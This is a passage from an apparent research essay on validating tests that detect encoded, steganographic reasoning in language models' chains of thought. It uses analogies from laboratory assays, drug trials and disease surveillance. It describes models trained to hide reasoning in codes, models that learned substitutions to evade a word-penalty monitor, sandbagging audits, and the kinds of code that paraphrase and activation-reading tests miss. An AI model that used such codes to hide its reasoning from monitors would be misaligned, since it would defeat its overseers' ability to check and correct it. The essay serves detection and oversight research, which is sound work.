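This is a serious problem for a test that reads activations. The test might pass its validation by detecting traces of narrow training, which would be absent from a production model that developed a code during a long and varied training run. The paraphrase test doesn't read activations, so these traces can't help it directly, but it may benefit from narrow training in another way. A model that has seen the code in every training example will probably use it all the time, whereas a code that arose on its own might appear in only a few chains of thought.

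Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the behaviour. One unrelated document for every ten training documents already weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the aim. But in one of the three models they tested, even the smallest addition also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil. Mixing could weaken a disguised code more, since a code is much harder to train than a false belief.

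Dilution appears to be only a partial fix. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the probabilities that the two versions of a model assign to each possible next token, instead of their activations, and record which tokens the training made more likely on unrelated text. Their method did better than the older one at every dilution they tried, including twice as much unrelated text as training text, so dilution had hidden the traces from the older method without removing them.

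*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) also works from output probabilities. Besides the content that researchers had meant to implant, it recovered characters that another model had invented when writing the training text. An encoding model trained on another model's chains could carry similar traces. A test could then seem to detect the code when it had only detected where the training text came from.

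A well-chosen blank would show whether a test is responding to the code or only to the theme and other traces of narrow training. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its method found the effect of training in all ten of the narrowly trained models it examined, and found nothing when there was no difference in training. The second result is reassuring, but a blank with no training difference is the easiest kind to pass. A matched copy given the same narrow training in plain words would be harder, because it would have the theme and the traces but not the code.

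The codes themselves may also be too easy to disrupt by paraphrasing. Most encoding models use a fixed codebook, which depends entirely on exact wording, the feature that paraphrasing changes most. The published schemes that survive paraphrasing, which Anwar and colleagues credit to Mathew and colleagues (2024) and Perry and colleagues (2025), use a different kind of code.

### Reasons to think they are too hard

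The researcher who builds a control usually also picks its code, and is likely to pick a convenient one. To get reliable training examples, Schulz and colleagues needed schemes that a program could apply to existing text. This ruled out every scheme that rewords the answer, which left mostly formatting. They acknowledge that their schemes may be unusually hard to learn, and that there might be an inconspicuous scheme that is easy to learn and works in any text. They consider this unlikely, partly because models free to design their own schemes didn't find one.

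If training favours codes that suit the model, a control that uses an awkward code may mislead testers about natural codes, the ones that arise on their own. A model that struggles with its code gains little accuracy from it, so its accuracy falls only slightly when rewording destroys the code. Testers might therefore underrate a rewording test that would easily catch a natural code.

Controls that are too hard to detect are less dangerous than controls that are too easy, which lead testers to trust negative results they shouldn't. Controls that are too hard make the detection limit look worse than it is, so testers claim less than they could. Still, a company that wrongly concludes a good test doesn't work may stop running it.

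A code can also be easy for one test and hard for another. If a model replaces a forbidden word with a close synonym, a judge would understand the text at once, but the rewording model might write the forbidden word back in, and the paraphrase test would then come out negative. Text written with an arbitrary codebook is instead hard for the judge to understand, and rewording it breaks the code.

### Codes learned under a penalty

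The closest examples to encoding that arises on its own come from experiments in which researchers penalised certain words and let the model find its own way around the penalty. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) rewarded small models for correct answers and reduced the reward when the chain of thought contained a word on a list, but did not suggest a code.

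| Task | Penalised words | What the models wrote instead | Evidence that the answer depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | Words and symbols for multiplication | Synonyms and similar-looking symbols | No direct check |
| Tracking a coin | "Heads" and "tails" | Two arbitrary letters | Accuracy fell from 98% to 55–56% when the researchers fixed the first letter |
| Questions about what characters in a story believe | The characters' names | Initials, nicknames, other names, nonsense syllables | Accuracy dipped as the names disappeared, then recovered |

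The coin task gives the best evidence that a model used its code. Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of the model's chain of thought, always using the same letter for the first flip, whatever the correct state was. Accuracy was close to 50%, which is about what a model that relied completely on the letter would score, since the letter is right about half the time. When they used the same opening without the letter, accuracy stayed at 98%.

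This is striking because the error was at the first step. When Schulz and colleagues corrupted the first value of a running sum in a much larger model, the later values almost never reflected the change. The small model in the coin task seems to have depended on its code from the start, perhaps because it could do less of the computation without writing it out.

Skaf and colleagues held back some names from training, and the model began to disguise those names at almost the same time as the ones it had been penalised for using. It had learned to disguise names rather than memorising a substitute for each one. But the held-back names appeared in the same kind of story as the training names, with the same type of question. The experiment doesn't show that a model penalised for using names would also disguise, say, a plan to cheat on a test, and Skaf and colleagues leave that to future work.

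Researchers disagree about how hidden this reasoning was. Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic if a particular monitor can't detect it and the model needs the specific tokens. Their monitor was a program that looked for exact strings, so a synonym was enough to evade it. Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning stays legible and is not concealed in innocuous text.

Schulz and colleagues seem right about the multiplication task, since anyone who can read the text can follow it. Some of the disguised names are also easy to read, because a reader who knows the story can usually work out whom an initial stands for. The arbitrary letters for the coin are closer to a real code, but context reveals much of their meaning. Anwar and colleagues found this with similar chains that used one code word for each side of the coin. When they made the Sentinel reason for longer before answering,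 it worked out the code words more often, and the steganographic gap shrank. So the coin experiment probably produced a weak, conspicuous form of encoded reasoning, and none of the three experiments produced steganographic reasoning.

Trained controls are still useful as evidence of which codes training favours. Where a substitute with a related meaning was available, the models tended to use it. The wording of the instructions also affected the code. In early runs, the instructions asked for the final answer in lower-case letters, and the model started writing names in lower case, which avoided the penalty, so Skaf and colleagues removed the instruction. A code that arose in a company's training run would presumably also depend on incidental details of the setup, so the company has good reason to build some of its controls in its own training pipeline, with a penalty added, rather than taking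 them all from elsewhere.

Skaf and colleagues' model had difficulty finding an arbitrary code for the coin task. Only one of the three final runs succeeded in six hours, and the model learned faster and more reliably when the researchers told it which words to use. A code that researchers assign may therefore differ from one that a model discovers, and it should be possible to measure the difference. Anwar and colleagues' coin-flip models have the same base model, but researchers chose their code words. Someone could put both kinds of model through the paraphrase test and the comparison of two readers, as a laboratory runs patients' samples and controls through two methods. If the results of the two tests were related in the same way for assigned and discovered codes, assigned codes would be more credible as stand-ins for discovered ones. This would be a small experiment with toy codes,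 but nobody seems to have done it.

### Comparing controls with each other

Testers can also compare a test's readings for different kinds of control at the same dose. If the readings differ widely, the controls cannot all represent a natural code.

Anwar and colleagues applied two methods, light and heavy rewording, to six loan codes with the same dose, and the results show how large the disagreement can be. The code in the capitals of headings survived only light rewording, the code in active and passive sentences survived neither, and the code in how favourably the summary read the facts survived both, so no natural code could behave like all three.

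Controls could differ just as much because of how researchers trained them. The steganographic gap behaved broadly as Anwar and colleagues expected on enciphered text, on the coin-flip models and on the model that learned a cipher. But these controls differed in model, task and dose as well as in method, so they can't show whether the same dose gives the same reading however the model learned its code. To test this, a researcher would teach one code to the same base model in two ways, bring both copies to the same dose, and compare the readings against a limit set beforehand. Repeating the test with a second family of models and a second task would show whether the result holds more widely.

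Agreement between controls is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a group of controls could agree closely and all be wrong. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* allows a laboratory to check a new batch of a control against the old batch instead of against patients' samples, but only if the old batch has already passed a reliable full assessment, which no encoding model has done. In Toll and colleagues' study, the controls with three different synthetic hormones agreed well with each other, but patients' samples were needed to show that they also behaved naturally.

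### Keeping the codes from the test's designers

Designers can unintentionally fit a test to the controls they know about. The heavy rewording prompt in the loan experiment targeted formatting, word choice and sentence structure, and the four codes it disrupted used exactly those features. The prompt may well be sensible, but testers can't infer from these results how well it would disrupt a code that nobody had thought to list.

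Research on traces of narrow training has a similar weakness. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that follow-up studies reuse the models and scoring system from Minder and colleagues' work. This makes the methods easy to compare, but the methods could gradually become tailored to those models.

The remedy is for one group to train the encoding models and another to run the test without knowing which models have a code or what the codes are. Kocher and colleagues describe a similar blind exercise in which auditors received five models and had to work out which were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. Two were underperforming and three were harmless decoys, but the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

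The group that runs the test should fix its rewording model, prompt and cut-off before it receives any models, and the other group should keep some codes unpublished for later rounds. Once the test's designers have seen which models they missed, those models are no longer a fair check on the next version of the test.

Withholding the codes from a test's designers keeps them from fitting the test to its controls, but it doesn't make the controls more natural. The people who invent the codes have read the same papers as the designers and may think of similar schemes. Some of the withheld controls should therefore use codes that the models found for themselves under a training penalty, rather than codes chosen by the group that trained them.

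### Reading the reasoning from activations

A second test is most useful if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. The paraphrase test depends on what happens when the wording changes. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) try to read the reasoning from the model's activations, without changing the text.

They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write its chain of thought in rot13, a letter-substitution cipher, and its answers in English. They then gave it 50 two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state where a certain astronaut was born. In its enciphered chains, the model named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

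To decode the chains, Fang and Marks used the logit lens, a technique that takes the activations at a middle layer and works out which token the model would produce if it stopped there. The procedure has four steps:

1. Apply the logit lens at every position in the enciphered chain and keep the most likely token.
2. Drop repeated words.
3. Have a small language model turn what remains into a readable English paragraph.
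4. Have a larger model grade how closely the paragraph matches the true reasoning, which Fang and Marks know because they can reverse the cipher.

Only the grader sees the true reasoning. The decoding itself uses neither the cipher nor the original model from before the training.

The lens mostly returned English words, even though the model was writing in cipher. The match was best around layer 58. Paragraphs made from that layer scored much higher than those from layer 40, and scores improved further when Fang and Marks kept only the lens's high-confidence tokens. Averaging over nearby layers barely helped. With the best settings, the procedure recovered a substantial part of the reasoning.

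Decoding a model's activations would complement the paraphrase test well. A rewording model would probably translate rot13 into plain English, so the paraphrase test would miss the code, but the activations would still reveal the reasoning. Activations may also reveal reasoning that a model does silently, so decoding them doesn't show that the text carries a code. The paraphrase test can help determine whether it does.

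But Fang and Marks warn that the way they made their control may have made the decoding easier. They enciphered the reasoning in the model's own English responses, then trained the model on those responses with a method that changes it only slightly. The easiest solution may have been to keep thinking in English and translate at the end. A code that developed during reinforcement learning might not map onto English so neatly, and the lens could then return nonsense. Their result is good evidence that activations can reveal a cipher laid over English, but much weaker evidence that they can reveal a code that a model developed on its own.

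Anyone who wants to use this model as a control would also have to check that it needs its cipher to answer the questions, because a large model can probably answer some two-step questions about famous people without writing anything down. They would then need to run the decoding procedure on blanks, such as chains of thought from an ordinary model. The study compares the decoded paragraphs with mismatched transcripts and with the raw cipher, which shows that the decoding recovers real content, but it doesn't measure how often the procedure would produce a plausible hidden topic from a blank.

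The sign of steganographic reasoning would be a decoded topic that differs from the visible one. Fang and Marks didn't test for this because their cipher was not disguised. The packing-puzzle models of Schulz and colleagues would be natural to test next.

### When the surrounding text changes

These remedies all concern the code, but a change in the matrix can spoil a comparison even when the code stays the same. People who look for hidden messages in photographs call this problem cover-source mismatch. A detector trained on one camera's pictures can make many more errors on another's, even when the messages are hidden the same way. The second camera has a different pattern of noise, which the detector may mistake for a message or which may mask a real one.

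Even a small shift in readings can make a test much less accurate. Suppose that readings from blanks follow a normal distribution, that the cut-off gives 5% false alarms, and that the test detects 95% of controls at a certain dose. If the new source raises every reading by one standard deviation, false alarms rise from 5% to 26%. Lowering every reading by the same amount cuts the detection rate from 95% to 74%, which is harder to notice because the only visible sign is fewer alarms.

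Chains of thought have the same problem. With Anwar and colleagues' weak Sentinel, readings for unencoded text varied so much between tasks that a threshold suited to school mathematics would have been badly wrong for coin flips.

Most controls also come from much smaller models than the ones testers worry about. Skaf and colleagues, for example, worked with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. A rewording model is usually far more capable than models this small and can follow everything they write. In Anthropic's tests, the rewording model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, whose chains it reworded. A rewording model that removes every code from a small model's chains might copy passages it doesn't fully understand from a large model's.

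For tests based on antibodies or similar reagents, ICH tells laboratories to take blank samples from at least ten individuals and add the drug to each one separately. At the lowest concentration the laboratory claims the test can measure, the result must be within 25% of the true value for at least 80% of the individuals. Laboratories must also test samples with a lot of fat or damaged blood cells, and samples from relevant patient groups, such as people with kidney disease.

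Testers could similarly put the same code, at the same dose, into chains from ten combinations of model and task, and report how many gave an acceptable reading. The combinations should include text where a hidden plan would matter most, such as an agent's long working notes on a programming project. If the test finds the code in eight of the ten combinations but misses it in those notes, an average over all ten would hide the most important failure.

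## When a null result counts as evidence

Once testers have measured how often a test detects encoded reasoning, they can calculate how strongly a negative result counts against its presence. A negative result is evidence of absence to the extent that it would have been less likely if encoded reasoning had been present. If the test would probably have come out negative either way, the result is weak evidence.

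Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe an extreme case from medicine. Doctors compared two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins in a trial of 100 patients, although they reported a calculation showing that they needed 1,800. Even if one treatment had been better by the amount the doctors considered worthwhile, the trial would have had only a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. The doctors found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, yet their data were compatible with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. By convention, a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. A negative result was therefore about as likely if one treatment was better by that amount as if the two were equal, so it was not evidence that they were equal.

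Taken literally, though, the title of the article is too strong. If two living species have a common ancestor, animals intermediate between them may once have existed, and a fossil of one would support the common ancestry. Failing to find such a fossil must then count against it, though usually only slightly, because so few animals leave fossils that the search would probably fail anyway.

### The likelihood ratio of a negative result

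If $d$ is the test's detection rate and $a$ its false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio of a negative result is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{negative} \mid \text{encoding})}{P(\text{negative} \mid \text{no encoding})} = \frac{1-d}{1-a}$$

After a negative result, the odds that the model encodes its reasoning are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the test's miss rate to its true-negative rate. Suppose the prior probability is 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and the test has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The miss rate is then 5% and the true-negative rate is 95%, so the ratio is about 0.053. The odds fall to about 1 to 171, a probability of 0.6%.

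The table shows other detection rates with the same 5% false-alarm rate, for people who start at 10% and at 50%.

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a negative result, starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 8.6% | 46% |
| 5% | 1 | 10% | 50% |

In the last row, the test flags encoding models no more often than blanks, so a negative result gives no evidence about whether a model encodes its reasoning. This was the case in the medical trial.

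Testers can also run the calculation backwards to find out how good a test has to be before they use it:

$$d \ge 1 - (1-a) \times \frac{\text{target odds}}{\text{starting odds}}$$

A null result can lower the probability of encoded reasoning from 10% to below 1% only if the test's true detection rate is at least 91.4%. If the starting probability is 50%, the rate must be at least 99.0%. A good score on a few positive controls doesn't establish the true rate. For 95% confidence that it is above 91.4%, the test would have to detect 34 out of 34 positive controls.

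False alarms have little direct effect on how strongly a negative result counts as evidence. If the false-alarm rate were 50% instead of 5%, and the detection rate stayed at 95%, a negative result would still lower the probability of encoded reasoning from 10% to 1.1%. False alarms do more harm indirectly, when testers respond by raising the cut-off or dismissing positive results, which lowers the detection rate.

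People will disagree about the starting probability, and there is no natural sample of encoded reasoning from which to estimate it. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on that probability, so testers who publish a detection rate and a false-alarm rate let each reader update their own starting probability.

### Assay sensitivity

The trial of 100 patients lacked what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an ICH guideline, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference proves that a trial had this ability. But when a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't have shown that it does.

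The guideline's remedy is to add a third group of patients, who receive a drug already known to work. If that drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug probably doesn't work. If neither does, the trial doesn't show whether the new drug works. The guideline applies the same logic to trials for side effects, which are closer to tests for encoded reasoning because the hoped-for result is negative. To show that its drug doesn't cause a certain side effect, a company should ordinarily include a group taking a drug that does.

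In tests for encoded reasoning, the three groups are the production model, a blank and an encoding model, and all three go through the same procedure. The published tests on production models had no encoding model, so they are like the two-group trial.

FDA accepts an indirect argument in some cases. A company can omit the placebo group if similar past trials regularly distinguished effective drugs from placebos and the new trial closely follows their design. This doesn't work for depression or anxiety, where drugs known to be effective often fail to beat a placebo. The paraphrase test has hardly any track record. It produced a response in Liu and colleagues' encoding models, but these were small models working on three kinds of puzzle with a codebook in the prompt, which is very different from a production model doing competition mathematics.

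The guideline also warns that a company trying to show no difference between treatments has much less incentive to run a careful trial than one trying to show that its drug beats a placebo, because mistakes tend to hide differences. A developer testing its own model for encoded reasoning usually hopes for a negative result, which clumsy rewording, easy problems and a small benchmark all make more likely.

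Part of the remedy is to require testers to show that any effect is smaller than a stated limit, which is harder to do with noisy measurements. Suppose two testers each measure a 0.5-point loss of accuracy after rewording, one with a standard error of 1.5 points and the other with 4 points (assumed values). Neither loss is statistically significant, so both could report that they found nothing. If they instead had to show with 95% confidence that the loss was below 5 points, the first would pass with an upper bound of 3.0 points and the second would fail with an upper bound of 7.1 points.

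Publishing the size of the loss and its uncertainty also lets other people combine results. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five were statistically significant, but all 24 combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths, so the other 19 results should not have been counted as evidence that the drugs didn't work.

A test can also have assay sensitivity on one set of tasks and lack it on another. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for reasoning that a model doesn't show, using a score based on six features of the model's output. On commonsense questions, after adjustment for length, an instruction-following model's score was not significantly positive in any of the 63 combinations of features. The researchers decline to conclude that the model does no hidden reasoning on such questions, and call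 the question set a weak instrument. Their other results support this reading. On the same questions, a model trained to reason had a positive score in only 52–57% of the combinations, while on school mathematics both models had one in 84–90%.

### Codes that the controls don't represent

The detection rate comes from controls, so it holds only for the kinds of code that the controls represent. Coverage, $c$, is the probability that encoding in the production model, if there is any, is of one of those kinds. The cautious assumption is that the test flags any other code no more often than it flags a blank. The effective detection rate is then

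$$d_{\text{eff}} = c\,d + (1-c)\,a$$

If we assume 60% coverage, a test with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has an effective detection rate of 59%. A negative result then lowers the probability of encoded reasoning from 10% to 4.6%, compared with 0.6% under full coverage. Getting below 1% would take about 96% coverage.

Making the test better at detecting the codes it already covers hardly helps:

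| Coverage | Probability after a negative result, if the test detects 95% of covered codes | If it detects all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 96% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 7.4% | 7.2% |

With perfect detection, the likelihood ratio is $1-c$. A laboratory with 60% coverage can therefore at best multiply the odds by 0.4, however many more controls it trains of the kinds it already has. It would gain much more from a new kind of control, provided that the test detects it.

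The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate $c$. It is a probability about codes nobody has seen, in models whose training might favour codes no researcher has thought of, and it may be low for several reasons. A figure like 60% would be a guess, though it may look like a measurement.

This objection seems right, and the best reply is to narrow the claim. Testers can say they found no encoding of the kinds their controls represent, which doesn't require a value for $c$. If the controls are encoding models like those of Liu and colleagues, for example, the claim would concern codes that substitute one word for another according to a fixed list. Readers can then judge for themselves how likely other codes are.

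A company deciding whether to trust its monitoring needs to know whether the model is hiding its reasoning in any way at all, which the narrower claim doesn't settle. Someone eventually has to judge the test's coverage, and the calculation is still useful because it shows how much coverage a conclusion requires. Anyone who lowers the probability of hidden reasoning from 10% to below 1% after a single negative result is assuming at least 91% coverage, even with a perfect test, and can be asked to defend that assumption.

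A blind trial with codes that another group invented would give some evidence about coverage. If the test detected half of the codes outside the original set, the effective detection rate in the 60% example would rise from 59% to 77%, and the probability of encoded reasoning after a negative result would be 2.6% instead of 4.6%. These figures hold only if a model's own codes resemble the invented ones.

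### Codes that a model rarely uses

A model might encode its reasoning in only one transcript in a thousand, perhaps when planning something it expects a monitor to object to. A test on a small sample would almost certainly miss this, even if it could detect the code in every transcript that contained it. If the test finds nothing, testers can only put an upper limit on how often the model uses a code.

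When none of $n$ patients suffers a side effect, drug safety researchers put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency at about $3/n$. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated at the planning stage that finding no liver trouble in 1,250 patients would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no harmful events, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

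The rule of three answers only the question about numbers. To account for thoroughness, let $s$ be the probability that the test detects the code in a transcript that contains it, and let $r$ be the share of transcripts that do. If there are no false alarms, the probability that all $n$ transcripts come out negative is

$$(1 - rs)^n \approx e^{-nrs}$$

This falls to 5% when $nrs$ is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

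$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

With 1,000 negative transcripts and a detection rate of 40% per transcript (both assumptions), the bound is 0.75%. With perfect detection, it would be 0.3%. A judge that misses many cases but is cheap to run can therefore still produce a useful bound if testers run it on enough transcripts.

Whether 0.75% is reassuring depends on how much the model is used. If it writes, say, a million transcripts a day, the bound allows up to 7,500 encoded ones a day. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 with the same test would take 750,000 transcripts, all testing negative.

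The formula works only if the false-alarm rate is almost zero. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary transcripts would flag about 50 of the 1,000, and the testers would have to examine each one before they could call the sample negative. If that examination wrongly cleared half of the flagged transcripts that did contain a code, the effective detection rate would fall from 40% to 20% and the bound would double to 1.5%. Therefore, $s$ must be the detection rate of the whole procedure, including the follow-up.

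How the testers picked their transcripts also matters. WOAH's *Animal health surveillance* (2022), a chapter of the World Organisation for Animal Health's code, requires surveys to allow for clustering, since infected animals tend to be in the same herd or pen. Encoded transcripts could cluster by task. Suppose the 1,000 transcripts are 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, and a task leads the model to use a code either every time or never. The testers have then sampled only 50 tasks, and the bound on the share of tasks that lead to a code is about 6%, even if 20 attempts are enough to reveal any code. If the test also misses all 20 encoded attempts at a task whenever it misses one, the bound is about 15%.

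### Showing that a country is free of disease

Veterinary authorities have worked on a similar problem for decades. Countries that export cattle have to show that their herds are free of certain infections, although no test is perfect and nobody can test every animal. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis et al., 2024) describes how the authorities choose a low prevalence, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely surveillance would be to find at least one case if the infection were present at that level. If that probability is high and surveillance finds no cases, they can say that the infection is probably either absent or rarer than the design prevalence.

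The design prevalence corresponds to the dose and the rate of use in tests for encoded reasoning, and authorities usually set it according to what is at stake. Under European rules, a country keeps its brucellosis-free status only if at least 99.8% of its herds are free of the disease. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* therefore assesses surveillance at prevalences of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.02% of herds, which are at most half the 0.2% that the rule allows.

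The standard method comes from *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007). It breaks surveillance down into a scenario tree, the sequence of events that has to happen before an infection leads to a positive result, and gives each event a probability. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this method to polio in Nigeria. A child's infection has to cause paralysis (0.5%), a health worker has to report the case (about 90%), someone has to collect adequate stool samples, and the laboratory has to find the virus in them (97%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a less than 0.5% chance of detecting any one infected child by this path.

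Testers could draw the same kind of tree for the paraphrase-and-retrain test. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a code appears in the collected chains, a 70% chance that rewording removes it, a 50% chance that the base model learns it from the originals, and an 80% chance that losing the code measurably lowers accuracy. All four numbers are assumptions, each conditional on the steps before it. The test then detects the code only 25% of the time, and a negative result lowers a 10% prior probability only to 7.7%. Raising the chance that the base model learns the code to 90% would nearly double the detection rate, to 45%. The tree shows which step to work on, but testers still need encoding models, which they can use to measure each step separately.

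Repeated negative results from a weak test can add up to useful evidence. Nightingale and colleagues estimate that polio surveillance in Nigeria from 2014 to 2016 had only a 5–9% chance each month of finding the virus if it was circulating at the design prevalence. If the chance was 7% every month, the probability of missing the circulating virus for 23 months in a row was about 19%. Starting from even odds, 23 negative months would then raise the probability that the virus was gone to about 84%. The full model, which also started from even odds but allowed for changes over time and between districts, gave 85%.

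In July 2016 the virus reappeared in Borno, in the northeast, and genetic evidence suggested that it had been spreading there undetected since about 2013. A 15% chance is not negligible, so the model wasn't wrong, but it relied on reporting rates that stayed well above target in the great majority of districts, even though conflict had made parts of Borno inaccessible and was expected to have disrupted surveillance. Surveillance was probably weakest where the virus was. A test for encoded reasoning would fail in the same way if it worked well on most tasks but not on those where a model has an incentive to hide its reasoning.

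An earlier polio forecast for Nigeria shows how an overestimated detection rate can do harm. In March 2015, modellers estimated an 84% probability that the virus had been eliminated. They also predicted that if it was still there, a case would appear by the end of the year with more than 99% probability. No case appeared. Anyone who accepted both figures would then have been 99.8% sure that polio was gone, half a year before it reappeared.

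The assumed design prevalence also made a large difference. When Nightingale and colleagues looked for an infection rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the model's estimated probability that infection was absent was already high by the middle of 2015. Higher prevalences are easier to rule out, so a tester can make almost any negative result look strong by testing for a large enough dose.

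Disease methods also account for the possibility that an infection comes back. After each negative period, the probability of freedom is

$$P_{t+1} = \frac{1 - q_t}{1 - q_t\,d}, \qquad q_t = (1 - P_t) + i - (1 - P_t)\,i$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that the infection is present, either because earlier tests missed it or because it has returned, and $i$ is the probability that it returns in any one period. For a language model, further training could introduce a code that wasn't there before. Suppose each new version has a 5% chance of acquiring one, and a test with a 50% detection rate and no false alarms comes out negative every time (all assumptions). The probability that the current version has a code then settles at about 5%, however many earlier versions have passed. An old negative result loses value with each training run, and only a better test, or less risky training, can lower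 that floor.

### Why repeated tests add less than they seem to

The Nigerian calculation treats the monthly results as independent and multiplies them. It does the same with its two sources of data, paralysed children and wastewater samples. The data on paralysed children alone give a 75% probability of freedom from infection, and the wastewater data alone give 65%. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives the full model's 85%. Nightingale and colleagues acknowledge that a cause such as inaccessibility could weaken both sources at once, which would make the combined figure too high. They found a weak correlation between the two and expect it to make little difference.

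For tests of encoded reasoning, the difference could be large, because a test that misses a code once will often miss it every time. Suppose a test detects half of all codes 95% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate, so its average detection rate is 50%. Testers run it three times and get three negative results. If they treated the runs as independent, they would apply the ratio of 0.53 three times and lower the probability that the model uses a code from 10% to 1.6%. The correct figure is 5.3%, barely below the 5.5% they had after the first run, because the second and third runs only confirm that the model doesn't use a code the test can detect.

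Adding a different version of the test may not help much either. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, with the assumed cut-off of 10 points, light rewording detected two of the six codes and heavy rewording detected four. Together they still detected only four (67%), because light rewording found nothing that heavy rewording had missed. If their misses had been independent, the expected figure would have been about 78%. Similarly, Anthropic's negative results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both relied on rewording by Claude Sonnet 4, so both tests would have missed any kind of code that Sonnet 4 leaves intact.

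Martin and colleagues include ways to allow for this lack of independence when they combine several kinds of surveillance. The simplest way for testers to do so is to run the second test on the controls that the first one missed. If $d_1$ is the detection rate of the first test and $d_{2|1}$ is the second test's detection rate on those misses, the probability that both miss a code is

$$(1 - d_1)(1 - d_{2|1})$$

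On this measure, light rewording adds nothing to heavy rewording, because it never detects either of the two codes that heavy rewording misses. A test with a mediocre overall record could add a great deal if it detected one of them. This is another reason to pair the paraphrase test with a comparison of two readers or a method that reads activations.

### Wording a negative result

When a laboratory tests water for the pesticide DDT and gets a reading below its critical level, it should report that the concentration is below the detection limit, according to *Decision limit and Detection capability*, a guide to validating chemical methods. It shouldn't report that the water contains no DDT, because it can't tell a false negative from a true one. Similarly, a loss below the cut-off of 3.5 points in the earlier hypothetical paraphrase test would mean that less than about 11% of steps were encoded,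 not that there was no encoded reasoning.

European law has made a similar change for scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats with a long incubation period and no test for live animals. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that a 2013 regulation replaced the country status "free" of classical scrapie with "negligible risk", because absolute proof of freedom from the disease is impossible.

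A justified negative statement about encoded reasoning has to specify the kinds of code that the controls represent, the smallest dose that the detection rate applies to, the tasks, the highest rate of use that the result allows, and the confidence level. Here is an example in which every number is an assumption:

> We examined 1,000 transcripts of this model's work on programming tasks, one per task, and found no encoded reasoning. Our test detects 40% of transcripts in which at least a tenth of the reasoning steps use a code in formatting or word choice. We are 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of the model's transcripts on such tasks contain that much encoding of these kinds. We have not validated the test for codes in the meaning or order of the steps.

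Omitting any of these makes the claim sound broader than the evidence allows. Readers would assume that the bound also applies to a single coded step if the report didn't state the dose. If it didn't name the tasks, they might apply the bound to conversations or scientific research, where the model writes differently and the test may recover less.

Even this statement is slightly too strong, because the 40% is itself an estimate. If the testers got that figure by detecting 24 of 60 controls, the lower 95% bound on the detection rate is about 29%, and the bound on the rate of use rises from 0.75% to about 1%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the testers can claim only 90% confidence in the result. They should also name the model version they tested, since further training could introduce a code.

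## Running and reporting a validation study

To make a statement like that, testers need to know how often their test detects encoding models and how often it flags blanks. They have to measure both before examining the production model, because someone who has seen the results can easily find a good reason to move the cut-off or drop an awkward control.

### Writing the protocol first

ICH expects a company to write a protocol before a validation study begins. In it, the company states the procedure's purpose, which aspects of its performance the study will check, and which results count as a pass. For a paraphrase test, the purpose might be to find out whether a certain model encodes its reasoning on programming tasks. The testers might set the target dose at a fifth of the reasoning steps, encoded through formatting or word choice, and require the test to flag every encoding model and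 no blank.

Suppose the test misses two of 34 encoding models, so the lower 95% bound on its detection rate is 83%. Testers who hadn't fixed the target dose in advance might notice that both of those models used their codes sparingly, and decide that they should not have been included. The result would then be 32 out of 32, with a lower bound of 91%, although the test is no better.

The protocol should also match the conditions of routine use. ICH says the number of repeats in the study should reflect the number in routine work. If testers normally reword each transcript once, a study that averaged four rewordings of each would halve the random variation from rewording and make the test look more sensitive than it is in practice.

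Software can change a study's conditions without anyone noticing. Schulz and colleagues point out that several hosts may serve a model under one name but at different numerical precision, which can shift its accuracy, so they fixed the host for most of their models. The rewording program that Liu and colleagues used can switch to another company's model if the first one fails, and then to synonym replacement. This helps an experiment finish, but a validation study should stop instead, because replacing synonyms would leave any code in the formatting intact. The program also stores and reuses each rewording, so rerunning a sample would not show how much rewordings vary.

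### What counts as one sample

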